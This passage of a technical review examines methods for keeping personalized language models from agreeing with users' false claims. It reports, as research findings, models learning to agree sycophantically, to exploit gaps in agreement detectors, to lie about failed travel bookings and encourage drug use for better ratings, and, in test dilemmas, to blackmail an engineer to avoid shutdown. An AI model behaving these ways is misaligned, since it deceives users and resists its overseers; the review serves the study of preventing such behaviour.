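Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint aimed at sycophancy itself. On a prompt that contains a false claim, the trained policy may agree no more often than the base policy did:

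$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A]$$

where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Many policies satisfy this, including the base policy itself. They choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi_\beta$, the policy that unconstrained training would produce, so as to keep as much as possible of what training on preferences achieved.

The solution follows from splitting that divergence into two parts. One part comes from how often the two policies agree with the user, and the other from which answers they give once they have agreed or corrected. The second part is zero if the new policy keeps $\pi_\beta$'s proportions among the agreeing answers and among the correcting ones. The first part is smallest if agreement comes down to the base rate $p$ and no further. The best policy therefore shrinks the probability of every agreeing answer by the same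 factor relative to the corrections, which is what happens when one subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer. The probability of agreement is then

$$\frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

with

$$m_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid A = 1\big], \qquad m_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid A = 0\big]$$

These are the average weights that training gives to agreeing and to correcting answers. The fraction equals $p$ when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

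$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

The penalty is zero on prompts where training would reduce agreement, so the model can correct people more often than the base policy did.

For the cardiologist whose reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, $m_1 = e$ and $m_0 = 1$ at $\beta = 1$. The penalty is 1, which brings agreement back from 40% to 20% and lowers her average reward on this prompt from 0.40 to 0.20. Of the policies that meet the constraint, the one closest to $\pi_\beta$ also scores highest on the original training objective, which combines the reward and the KL penalty, so no policy can meet the constraint with a smaller drop in that objective.

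The right penalty, $\lambda^*$, can change with the strength of optimization, $\beta$. In the earlier example, every correction scored 1, one in twenty agreeing answers scored 3, and the rest scored 0. For these scores, $\lambda^*$ is 0 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.53 at $\beta = 2$. The average rewards favour correction, so a developer who set the penalty from them would use no penalty at either strength.

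This constraint suits personalization because it doesn't change the proportions among corrections. If unconstrained training would make technical corrections three times as likely as plain ones for the cardiologist, they stay three times as likely. But it also doesn't change the proportions among agreeing answers, so the 20% of answers that still endorse A will shift towards the versions she finds most appealing.

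The constraint also lets the base policy's errors persist. If the base policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, the trained policy is allowed to do the same. The worst model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with nearly half of the messages even without a user profile. A developer who used it as the base policy could satisfy the constraint without lowering that rate.

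Nothing in the derivation requires the limit to be the base rate. For a limit $c$, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p\,(1-c)\,m_1}{(1-p)\,c\,m_0}\right)$$

With a limit of 5%, the cardiologist's penalty rises from 1 to 2.56. A stricter limit reduces her reward more and makes it more important to distinguish agreement from correction accurately.

The penalty applies only to false claims, so somebody has to label the claims in the training prompts. If a developer skipped this step and penalized all agreement, the assistant would overcorrect. For example, suppose the base policy confirms a true claim 80% of the time and the user has no preference either way. Training with a one-point penalty at $\beta = 1$ would lower that rate to 60%.

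### An average can hide a person

Dai and colleagues originally wanted a limit on every answer, but they settled for a limit on the average cost because it is hard to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Shapira and colleagues offer a similar simplification. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a great deal of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty that limits average agreement across all false claims.

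If the average also runs over users, it can hide a high rate of false agreement for one of them. Suppose nine users reward correction by one point and a tenth rewards agreement by one point. At $\beta = 1$, the assistant agrees with false claims about 8% of the time for each of the nine and about 40% of the time for the tenth, which is twice the base policy's rate. The mean is about 12%, well under a 20% limit, so the multiplier stays at zero. Up to 36% of users could share the tenth user's preference before the average reached the limit.

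Even then she would get only partial protection. If half of the users rewarded agreement, mean agreement would be 24%, and a shared penalty of 0.3 points would reduce it to 20%. But the agreement rate would still be 34% for users who like agreement, compared with 6% for those who like correction.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They show that it happens in practice, though they study harmful answers rather than false agreement, and variation across prompts rather than users. In one comparison, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with Safe RLHF. Its average cost fell to −6.92, well below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers still exceeded the limit. Their method replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe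 one. This reduced the share of violations to 9%, and the answers were slightly more helpful than before safety training. On other prompts, GPT-4 judged 69% of the answers safe, compared with 46% for Safe RLHF.

The same change would work for users. The constraint would average each user's excess over the limit instead of her rate of agreement. The ten users would then have an average excess of 2 points instead of a margin of 8, so the penalty would keep rising until no user exceeded the limit. The table compares three kinds of constraint, each with a limit of 20%, for these ten users.

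| Constraint | Nine users who reward correction | Tenth user | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 8% | 40% | One multiplier, but no protection for individuals |
| Worst user, with one shared penalty | 3% | 20% | Everyone gets the penalty that one user needs |
| Each user separately | 8% | 20% | A multiplier and a set of measurements for every user |

The last two set the same requirement, since the worst user is within the limit only if everyone is, but the developer enforces them differently. If the detector is accurate, the shared penalty seems harmless here because it only gives the nine users even more corrections. But if the detector sometimes mistakes a polite correction for agreement, training penalizes such corrections for all ten users as heavily as it does for the tenth.

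The worst user is also hard to identify. With 100 test questions per user, chance alone moves a measured rate of 20% by about 4 points in either direction. Among 1,000 users whose true rate is 20%, the highest measured rate would be around 33%, and a multiplier that followed this figure would keep rising even though no user was worse than the rest. Protecting groups instead of individuals, as Nguyen and colleagues do with their worst-group objective, makes the measurements more reliable, but a group's average can hide one user's high rate.

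The calibration method of Chittepu and colleagues suggests a less laborious way to enforce a separate constraint for each user. The calibration drafts come from a frozen base model, and whether a draft agrees with a false claim doesn't depend on who reads it. A developer could therefore generate and label the drafts once, score them with each user's reward model, and store one multiplier per user. This would be less simple if user profiles in the prompt changed the drafts.

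When the system chooses the best of several drafts, only their ranking matters, so a small change in the multiplier can change agreement abruptly. With four drafts, a penalty slightly below one point would leave the cardiologist's agreement rate at 59%, and one slightly above would cut it to 0.2%. Real rewards vary more from answer to answer, so the change would be smoother, but the developer should still measure agreement in the finished system.

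Constraints that work through training have their own drawbacks. Safe RLHF trains three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). The model and the multiplier can also overshoot in turn and oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) tries to solve this with more stable updates. Finally, a model that met its constraint during training may violate it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee against this, and proposes a method that bounds the probability of a violation.

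Averaging affects personalized reward models too. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that these models predict choices less accurately for people with unusual preferences. On PersonalLLM, the method by Poddar and colleagues was 87% accurate for users with common preferences and 50% accurate for those with rare ones, while the method by Li and colleagues was 89% and 70% accurate. Zhao and colleagues trained a specialist reward model for each group, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. The single model was 91% and 75% accurate, improving on both methods for both groups.

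A reward model that serves unusual users better could harm factual correction. If a strong preference for agreement is rare, an ordinary personalized reward model may partly miss it, so a user with that preference gets more corrections than she would choose. The improved model would learn her preference more accurately, so she would have more need of a constraint that enforces correction.

### Agreement penalties in practice

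The best-known test of an agreement penalty is older than the theorem. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic answers from the activity of a reward model as it scores them. They then subtracted the probe's sycophancy score $S$ from the reward $R$:

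$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

They set $\lambda$ by a rule of thumb. Among answers to the same prompt, the penalty should vary about three-quarters as much as the original reward, so that the reward still counts for more.

In the test, a language model gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said she liked the poem, and once after she said she disliked it. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. If the model ignores the user's opinion, its feedback should be equally likely to become more positive in both cases, so the gap between the two frequencies measures sycophancy. As the number of drafts in best-of-$N$ increased, up to 32, the gap widened under the original reward and narrowed under the corrected one.

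The gap narrowed, so the penalty was larger than needed to prevent amplification. That may be good for feedback on poems, but poems have no correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual correction. It also involved no reinforcement learning and used the same reward for all users. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and their method needs access to the reward model's internals.

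Mohsin and colleagues later used an agreement penalty as one of five reward terms in reinforcement learning, again for all users alike. Removing the penalty brought back hedging and agreement but hardly changed drift under pressure (0.034 without it, 0.031 with it), so resistance to pressure seems to have come mostly from the other terms. The researchers didn't repeat their independent test, SycophancyEval, without the penalty. The reward weights were also fixed, so none of this tests a constraint.

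Mytsyk and colleagues compared their reward, which needs no agreement detector, with three earlier ways of reducing sycophancy, but not with the probe penalty.

### When the detector is wrong

Every method in this section except the KL penalty needs a way to measure the unwanted behaviour. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier or a linear probe. They warn that users and models often convey a stance through framing or selective emphasis, which makes soft endorsement hard to tell from neutrality. Any detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not test how serious this problem is.

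A small calculation suggests that the detector's misses could be a very serious problem. Suppose the base policy agrees with the cardiologist 20% of the time, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps those that never endorse A outright but leave out the evidence against it. Measured agreement is then 18%. If the developer applies the no-amplification constraint using this detector, measured agreement stays at 18% whatever the optimization strength $\beta$. But with a one-point reward for agreeing, true agreement rises to 23% at $\beta = 1$, 31% at $\beta = 2$ and 65% at $\beta = 4$. This happens because the penalty applies only to agreement the detector catches, so training shifts the policy towards agreement it misses.

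Personalization could make agreement harder to detect. A user who likes tactful answers will reward those in which agreement is hardest to distinguish from politeness. A detector that misses 10% of agreement on average may miss far more in her assistant's answers, and its average accuracy across all users would not show this.

The detector can also make the opposite error, flagging a correction that begins by acknowledging the appeal of A. This harms personalization rather than truth, because the penalty pushes the assistant towards bluntness even with a user who prefers warmth.

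Developers can reduce these risks by using a different detector to measure agreement than the one in the penalty, and by having people check some of the trained model's answers. They can also retrain the detector on those answers, since training may have produced kinds of agreement that were rare before. Weaker optimization also helps, as the calculation shows, but it reduces personalization.

### From the theorem to personalized training

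Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is the smallest one that prevents amplification, but the proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. They also did not train a model with the correction; their experiments measured reward tilt and its effects. They consider it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy with a reliable detector, but leave open whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

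The nearest work on constrained personalized training may be *SafeCRS* (2026), which trains a conversational recommender system to respect safety constraints that differ between users. It might avoid horror films for someone with a history of trauma, or non-halal food for someone who doesn't eat it. The system has to work out each user's limits. A constraint on false agreement would be simpler in that the same limit could apply to everyone. But it would also have to hold when a user's own feedback favors agreement, which would make it harder to enforce than limits she wants respected.

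## Does training on examples of disagreement last?

Truthfulness rewards and constraints both require a way to judge correctness during personalized training. A developer can do some of this work earlier by training the model on conversations in which a user is wrong and the assistant says so. These examples are easy to make because the developer picks the claim and already knows whether it is true. It is less clear whether the model will keep correcting users once it is trained on one user's preferences.

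### Making the user's opinion uninformative

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) described an early method in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They turned labelled text from 17 public datasets into true or false claims. For example, if a dataset labels a film review as positive, the claim that the review is positive is true and its negation is false. A fixed template then has a user introduce himself as a linguistics professor, agree or disagree with the claim, and ask for the model's view. The target answer depends only on whether the claim is true. The professor's opinion is unrelated to that, so following it doesn't help the model in training.

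A model can learn this rule only from claims it can already judge. On other claims, the target answers look random, and the model may learn to guess whenever a user gives an opinion. The researchers therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims with the opinions removed and dropped the claims it got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was almost perfect on the main test when they dropped every such claim, and erratic when they dropped none.

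That test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user gave one. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them whatever the user thought, although the training data contained no arithmetic. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse and always accepted them. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often.

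All of this training was shared by all users, and the models are now old. The test also contained only false sums, so a model that rejected every sum would have passed. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums, but found that the models couldn't reliably recognize them even when the prompt included no user opinion.

Examples with more varied kinds of pressure are harder to control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assigned a tactic, such as flattery or claimed authority, to each message in their SycoDrift test set and had a language model write the message. Two automated judges that weren't given the assignments both detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of a sample, but both rated it the main tactic in only 23.3%. A developer who asks a model for a thousand training examples of claimed authority would probably get a similar mixture of tactics.

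### When the user is right

Real users' opinions carry information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cardiologist endorses 90% of true claims about heart drugs and 30% of false ones. Her endorsement then triples the odds that a claim is true. If the assistant had given the claim a 40% chance, it should now give it 67%. If it had given the claim 1%, it should now give it only about 3%. Ignoring her therefore reduces accuracy only a little on claims the model already classifies reliably, which are the ones the filter keeps, but a lot on claims where its estimate is uncertain. A model trained on the reliable claims may go on to ignore her on the uncertain ones.

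The best evidence that this happens comes from *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, in which models fine-tuned on disagreement examples accepted fewer than half of users' valid corrections. The same models without that fine-tuning, told only to think step by step, accepted 61% to 75%. Fine-tuning seems to have lowered acceptance by 27 to 40 percentage points, though the step-by-step prompt may itself make models more accepting.

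The study's own method, SMART, trains the model's reasoning as well as its answers. A search program explores many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more where the model is less certain of what to write next. Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer,

$$r_t = H(Y \mid z_{t-1}) - H(Y \mid z_t)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $Y$ is the answer and $z_t$ is the reasoning up to step $t$. A complete line of reasoning earns a further reward if it ends in the correct answer, and reinforcement learning then uses both. The second reward seems essential. A step such as "the user is a professor, so the answer must be A" also reduces uncertainty.

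The table compares the methods on two of the three models. Accuracy is measured on questions where the user asserts something wrong, and acceptance is measured on valid corrections of the model's own mistakes. None of the methods personalizes the model.

| Method | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: acceptance | Qwen2.5: accuracy | Qwen2.5: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt only | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
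| Fine-tuning on disagreement examples | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

When the question contained no user error, Mistral scored 48.4% and Qwen2.5 56.7%, so SMART recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did so without the overcorrection, which suggests that a model can learn to resist false claims without becoming stubborn. Better examples explain only part of the gain, since ordinary fine-tuning on SMART's reasoning raised accuracy to only 28.5% and 32.8%.

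The user's correction was always right in the acceptance test, so a model that always gave in would score 100%. SMART's good results on both tests make it unlikely that giving in explains its score, but a better test would take the questions a model first got wrong and have the user suggest the right answer half the time and a different wrong answer the other half.

### Answering as if the opinion were absent

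SMART and the recipe by Wei and colleagues both require knowing the correct answers. Consistency training instead trains the model to match the answers it gives when users don't pressure it, on the assumption that those answers are good. In the Google DeepMind study *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of this training.

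The first works on the model's output. The developer takes a clean question $x$, samples the model's answer to it, and adds a cue $c$ to the question, such as a remark that the user likes option A. Fine-tuning then makes the clean answer more probable in the presence of the cue:

$$y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \pi(y \mid c, x)$$

The second form penalizes the squared difference between the activations the model computes with the cue and those it computed without it. The comparison covers only the text that follows the cue and is the same in both prompts. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested.

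| Model | Before training | Output form | Activation form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The output form changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points in every model. The gains were smallest for Gemini, which had the least room to improve. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than on its own fresh answers, lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it follow users' suggestions more often than before. Anyone reusing an old set of disagreement examples should probably regenerate the answers first.

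Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, went a step further. Their model answers the question with the cue in place, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that answer while seeing only the clean question. Training lowers

$$\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c, x) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

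so the model gets feedback on the mistakes it makes now, and not only on a fixed set of good answers. Across three models, the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the output form above. That form also cost one model 28 points on a mathematics test, a kind of loss that the newer method largely avoided.

These tests used only cues that pointed to a wrong answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested cues that pointed to the right answer. They trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training, and counted a result as selective if right cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. None of the eight combinations of model and method came close to that threshold. In seven, right cues lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong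 ones, and in the eighth, training barely reduced the influence of wrong cues. Making the targets in the output form of this training depend on whether the cue was correct mostly weakened its effect on both kinds of cue.

This is to be expected, because the loss is lowest when the cue makes no difference. How much harm it does depends on the cue. A bare "I believe the answer is B" from a stranger is weak evidence, so discounting it does little harm. An expert's considered view or a reason is stronger evidence, but the cues in this experiment included neither, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models would also discount arguments. The contrastive prompts of Mohsin and colleagues, which pair the same opinion with evidence for and against it, are one way to train models to distinguish opinions from evidence.

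### From a cue to a profile

Consistency training could treat a user profile as the cue. The developer would sample an answer without the profile, then train the model to give the same answer when the profile is in the prompt. If the cardiologist's profession makes the model more likely to recommend treatment A, this training would remove that effect. It would also remove the technical vocabulary that suits her, because the answer sampled without the profile isn't tailored to her.

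Suppose that each answer $y$ consists of factual content $f$ and a style $s$, and let $u$ be the profile. The distance that the output form tries to reduce then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid u,x)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(f \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(f \mid u,x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(s \mid f,x)\,\|\,\pi(s \mid f,u,x)\big)\Big]$$

Truth invariance requires making the factual part small and leaving the style part alone, but in practice the style part can easily be larger. Suppose the profile has the wanted effect of raising the share of technical answers from 20% to 65%, and the unwanted effect of raising the share that recommend A from 20% to 30%. If the two effects are independent, the style part is 0.43 and the factual part is 0.03. About 94% of what the training would be pushing against would then be personalization the developer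 wanted.

One remedy is to have a model rewrite the clean answer in the user's preferred style and train on the result. The rewriting can soften a correction, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspected had happened in their own warm training data, so a second check should confirm that the rewrite keeps the recommendation and the reasons for it. The activation form seems less suitable, since the activations it matches presumably encode style as well as content.

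The developer must also decide what counts as a clean prompt. Deleting the whole profile of the patient with kidney disease would train the model to ignore her disease when she asks about a dose, but the disease is irrelevant when she asks who discovered insulin. No fixed list of removable fields will work for every question, so the developer needs a way to judge, for each training example, which parts of the profile bear on the answer.

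### New wording and new situations

Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When the test cue also came before the question, all four methods removed at least 80% of the errors it caused. When it came after the answer options, the methods that match activations or attention patterns removed only 14% to 28%. A model trained to ignore a profile at the top of the prompt might therefore still defer to a user who adds "and I'm a cardiologist" at the end of her question. Varying the cue's position in training should help, though the weakness may just reappear elsewhere.

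The wording of a user's challenge also matters. LLaMA2 trained with SMART scored 51.6% when users challenged its correct answers by asking whether it was sure, the usual phrase, and 38.9% when the challenge was more tentative. Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement, in which users assert errors, did not transfer to cases where users questioned the model's own correct answers. The fine-tuned model scored 8.2% in those cases, below the untrained model's 12.4%.

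Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of misbehaviour. Their main tests put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But training this close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

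A dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the near-identical scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the audits. The quality of the answers mattered most. When Claude didn't rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%. These results don't concern factual correction or personalization, but they suggest that an example in which the assistant explains why the evidence favours treatment B may teach more than one in which it only refuses to endorse A.

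Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes synthetic training data aimed directly at sycophancy, again used in training shared by all users. In a sample of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal advice, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was twice as common when people pushed back (18% against 9%). Anthropic identified ways people pushed back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create synthetic conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them.

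The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other kinds of advice. The test was demanding because the model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. But selecting conversations where its predecessors failed also favours the newer model. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the synthetic data, because much else changed between the models. It also reports no measure of overcorrection, which would be useful because a flood of detail sometimes contains a good reason to change one's mind.

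### Personalizing the model afterwards

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their gains lasted through further training. They ran reinforcement learning on models that had learned from documents about Claude's principles, and the improvement survived. But the rewards favoured harmless behaviour, so they pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. The researchers do not claim that their methods would hold up where rewards encourage a model to cheat. When a user prefers agreement, training on that user's preferences rewards the model for agreeing, which works against the earlier training.

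No published study seems to have trained a model to disagree, personalized it to individual users and then tested again whether it corrects their factual errors. Jain and colleagues write more broadly that little is known about how much system prompts, memory profiles and alignment methods each contribute to sycophancy.

Optimization theory gives a rough prediction of how well the effect lasts. Suppose disagreement training lowers the rate of agreement with false claims from 20% to 2%, and the developer then uses that model as the base policy for personalization. If a user's reward is one point higher for agreement, then at $\beta = 1$ (with $\beta$ again the strength of optimization) agreement rises to 5%. For a user with a 2.9-point gap it rises to 28%, compared with 83% if the developer had skipped the disagreement training. This protection is substantial but limited, because the disagreement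 training lowered the log-odds of agreement by about 2.5, and a reward gap of 2.5 points cancels that. Repeated rounds of personalization also weaken the protection if each starts from the latest model. With a one-point gap, agreement rises from 2% to 5%, then 13%, then 29%.

Real training could go better than this, because a model that almost never agrees with false claims produces few agreeing answers for the reward to reinforce. It could also go worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training an open model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised sycophancy even though the data seemed neutral. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase, and removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. If per-user preference training has the same effect, it might weaken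 factual correction even for a user whose comparisons concern only style.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training. Its results suggest instead that sycophancy is largely in place before preference training begins, and that preference training often adds little to it. Both papers studied training shared by all users, and neither tested training on feedback from the person the assistant is answering.

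The closest experiment to that is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained one shared model on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with some of each user's background in the prompt. The original model, Llama 3 8B, had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Within a few rounds, it was lying about failed travel bookings and encouraging drug use to users who wanted to hear that, because those answers earned better ratings.

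In the therapy scenario, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and treated everyone else properly. This is less surprising given the formula for the best policy, which sets the probabilities separately for each prompt. The prompt includes the user's background, so the share of susceptible users doesn't appear in the formula. A smaller share gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't reduce the reward for the harmful answer.

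Two countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing general safety data into every round reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when that data made up 75% of the training set, although the model looked safer on standard tests. The other countermeasure was to have a second model, GPT-4o mini, veto bad conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions of this, including one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was reliably best. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. In the therapy and politics scenarios, it still picked up harmful habits from borderline conversations that GPT-4o mini had let through.

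The users were simulated and the scenarios extreme, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a product. The safety data was also general, and examples of disagreement matched to the scenarios might have worked better. But Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate adapter for each user. An adapter trained only on the cardiologist's ratings wouldn't need to distinguish her from other users.

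The same formula may explain why the general safety data did so little. Training on other prompts doesn't change which answer scores highest on a susceptible user's prompts, as long as the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Disagreement examples would therefore have to resemble the conversations they are meant to protect, and stay in the training data for as long as personalization continues. The cardiologist's examples would have to include her profile, questions about heart drugs, and both correct and incorrect claims, and someone other than her would have to judge which claims are correct.

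## Can facts be kept apart from personalization when the model answers?

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and limit what a user's profile can affect when the model answers. This requires no training on the user's choices, and the developer can change or remove the limits at any time. A truthfulness reward or disagreement training is therefore worth the expense only if it works better than these limits. Nearly all tests of such limits use prompt personalization.

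### Answer first, personalize second

The simplest approach is to withhold the user's profile until the model has worked out the facts. In Pref-Aligner, a method by Okite and colleagues, the model first answers the question without seeing the user's preferences. A second model call then edits that answer to fit the preferences, changing only what it needs to. For the cardiologist, the first call would recommend treatment B based on the evidence, and the second would put the recommendation into technical language.

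When the prompt included a preference, Llama 3 70B missed 5.6% of the multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly without one. Pref-Aligner reduced this to 1.1%, and to 1.2% when the researchers mixed in preferences unrelated to the question. Asking models to reason step by step, showing them examples or having them criticize their own answers did not consistently help. Some of the original misses may not have been factual errors, because answers written to suit a preference more often failed to name any of the lettered options.

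The same results may also show a drawback. The share of questions on which Llama 3 70B gave a wrong answer or ignored the preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5%. But if these figures cover the same questions as the ones above, the share it answered correctly while ignoring the preference rose from 3.4% to 5.4%.

Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger loss of preference fit when they compared TriAlign with two-step prompting of this kind. On MMLU-Pro with stated preferences, two-step prompting cut preference fit from 69.1% to 41.7%, while TriAlign kept it at 69.7%. On competition mathematics, two-step prompting was slightly more accurate, and training with TriAlign was better only in style. Their preference score covers complexity and structure, which are probably harder to change in a finished answer than tone or length.

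Hiding the profile also hides any facts in it that bear on the answer, such as a patient's kidney disease, and an editing step limited to light changes is unlikely to fix the resulting error. The developer has to include such facts in the first call and withhold the rest. The first call still includes any pressure in the user's message, such as the cardiologist writing that she is sure A is better. Okite and colleagues didn't test messages like this, or whether the editing step softens corrections.

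### Removing the effect of a user's history

Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), by Sun and colleagues, leaves the user's history in the prompt and changes the model's internal activity. Let $h(x,u)$ be the activity at some layer when the model reads question $x$ with history $u$, and $h(x)$ the activity without the history. The difference is the shift that the history causes:

$$v_u = h(x,u) - h(x)$$

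The first step is to choose a layer. The researchers run the model with and without the user's history, appending the same answer each time, and measure how probable the correct answer is at every layer. They do this for factual questions that the model gets wrong because of the history, and for questions about the user that it gets right only with the history. They then pick the layer where the history makes the largest difference across both kinds of question. In all three models tested, this was a late layer.

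Next they train a probe on that layer's activity to tell the two kinds of example apart. The probe outputs a number $\hat p$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the risk that the history is distorting a factual answer.

The last step uses $\hat p$ in one of three ways. The hard variant subtracts $v_u$ whenever $\hat p$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, which restores the activity the model would have had without the history. The soft variant always adds $\gamma(\hat p - 0.5)\,s$. Here $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $s$ is the average activity on factual questions answered correctly without the history, minus the average on personal questions answered correctly with it. A high $\hat p$ therefore pushes the model away from the history, and a low one pushes it towards the history. The mixed variant combines the two:

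$$\tilde h = \begin{cases} h(x,u) - v_u & \text{if } \hat p \ge \tau \\ h(x,u) + \gamma(\hat p - 0.5)\,s & \text{if } \hat p < \tau \end{cases}$$

The table gives accuracy on the two kinds of question in PFQABench, averaged over three models and four ways of supplying the history. The last two columns cover only one of these combinations, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved conversations.

| Variant | Factual, average | Personal, average | Factual, Llama | Personal, Llama |
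|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.3% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Hard | 79.4% | 30.6% | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Soft | 28.7% | 36.0% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Mixed | 78.9% | 34.7% | 80.4% | 34.8% |

Removing the shift recovered most of the lost accuracy, while weakening it did little. The mixed variant achieved this recovery while losing about one point on personal questions. The best threshold ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, depending on the model and how the history was supplied. In most cases, though, accuracy stayed stable across a wide range of intermediate values, so the method doesn't depend on a precisely tuned threshold.

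The probe may have learned to recognize the type of question rather than distortion. All its examples of harm were factual questions and all its examples of benefit were questions about the user, so it could do well by telling the two types apart. If so, hard steering would amount to ignoring the user's history whenever a question isn't about the user. A developer could do that without changing the model's internals, by sorting the questions first and leaving the history out of the prompt for factual ones.

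The cardiologist's question about treatments doesn't fit either type, because her profile should affect the wording of the answer but not the recommendation. Subtracting $v_u$ would remove her technical vocabulary along with any bias towards A. Sun and colleagues scored only whether answers were correct, so their results would not show this loss.

### Choosing which memories to use

An assistant with long-term memory saves notes about its user and retrieves some of them for each new question. *OP-Bench* found that models gave these retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length, which is a reason to try filtering out irrelevant ones. Self-ReCheck does this by having the model assess each retrieved memory and keeping only those it judges relevant.

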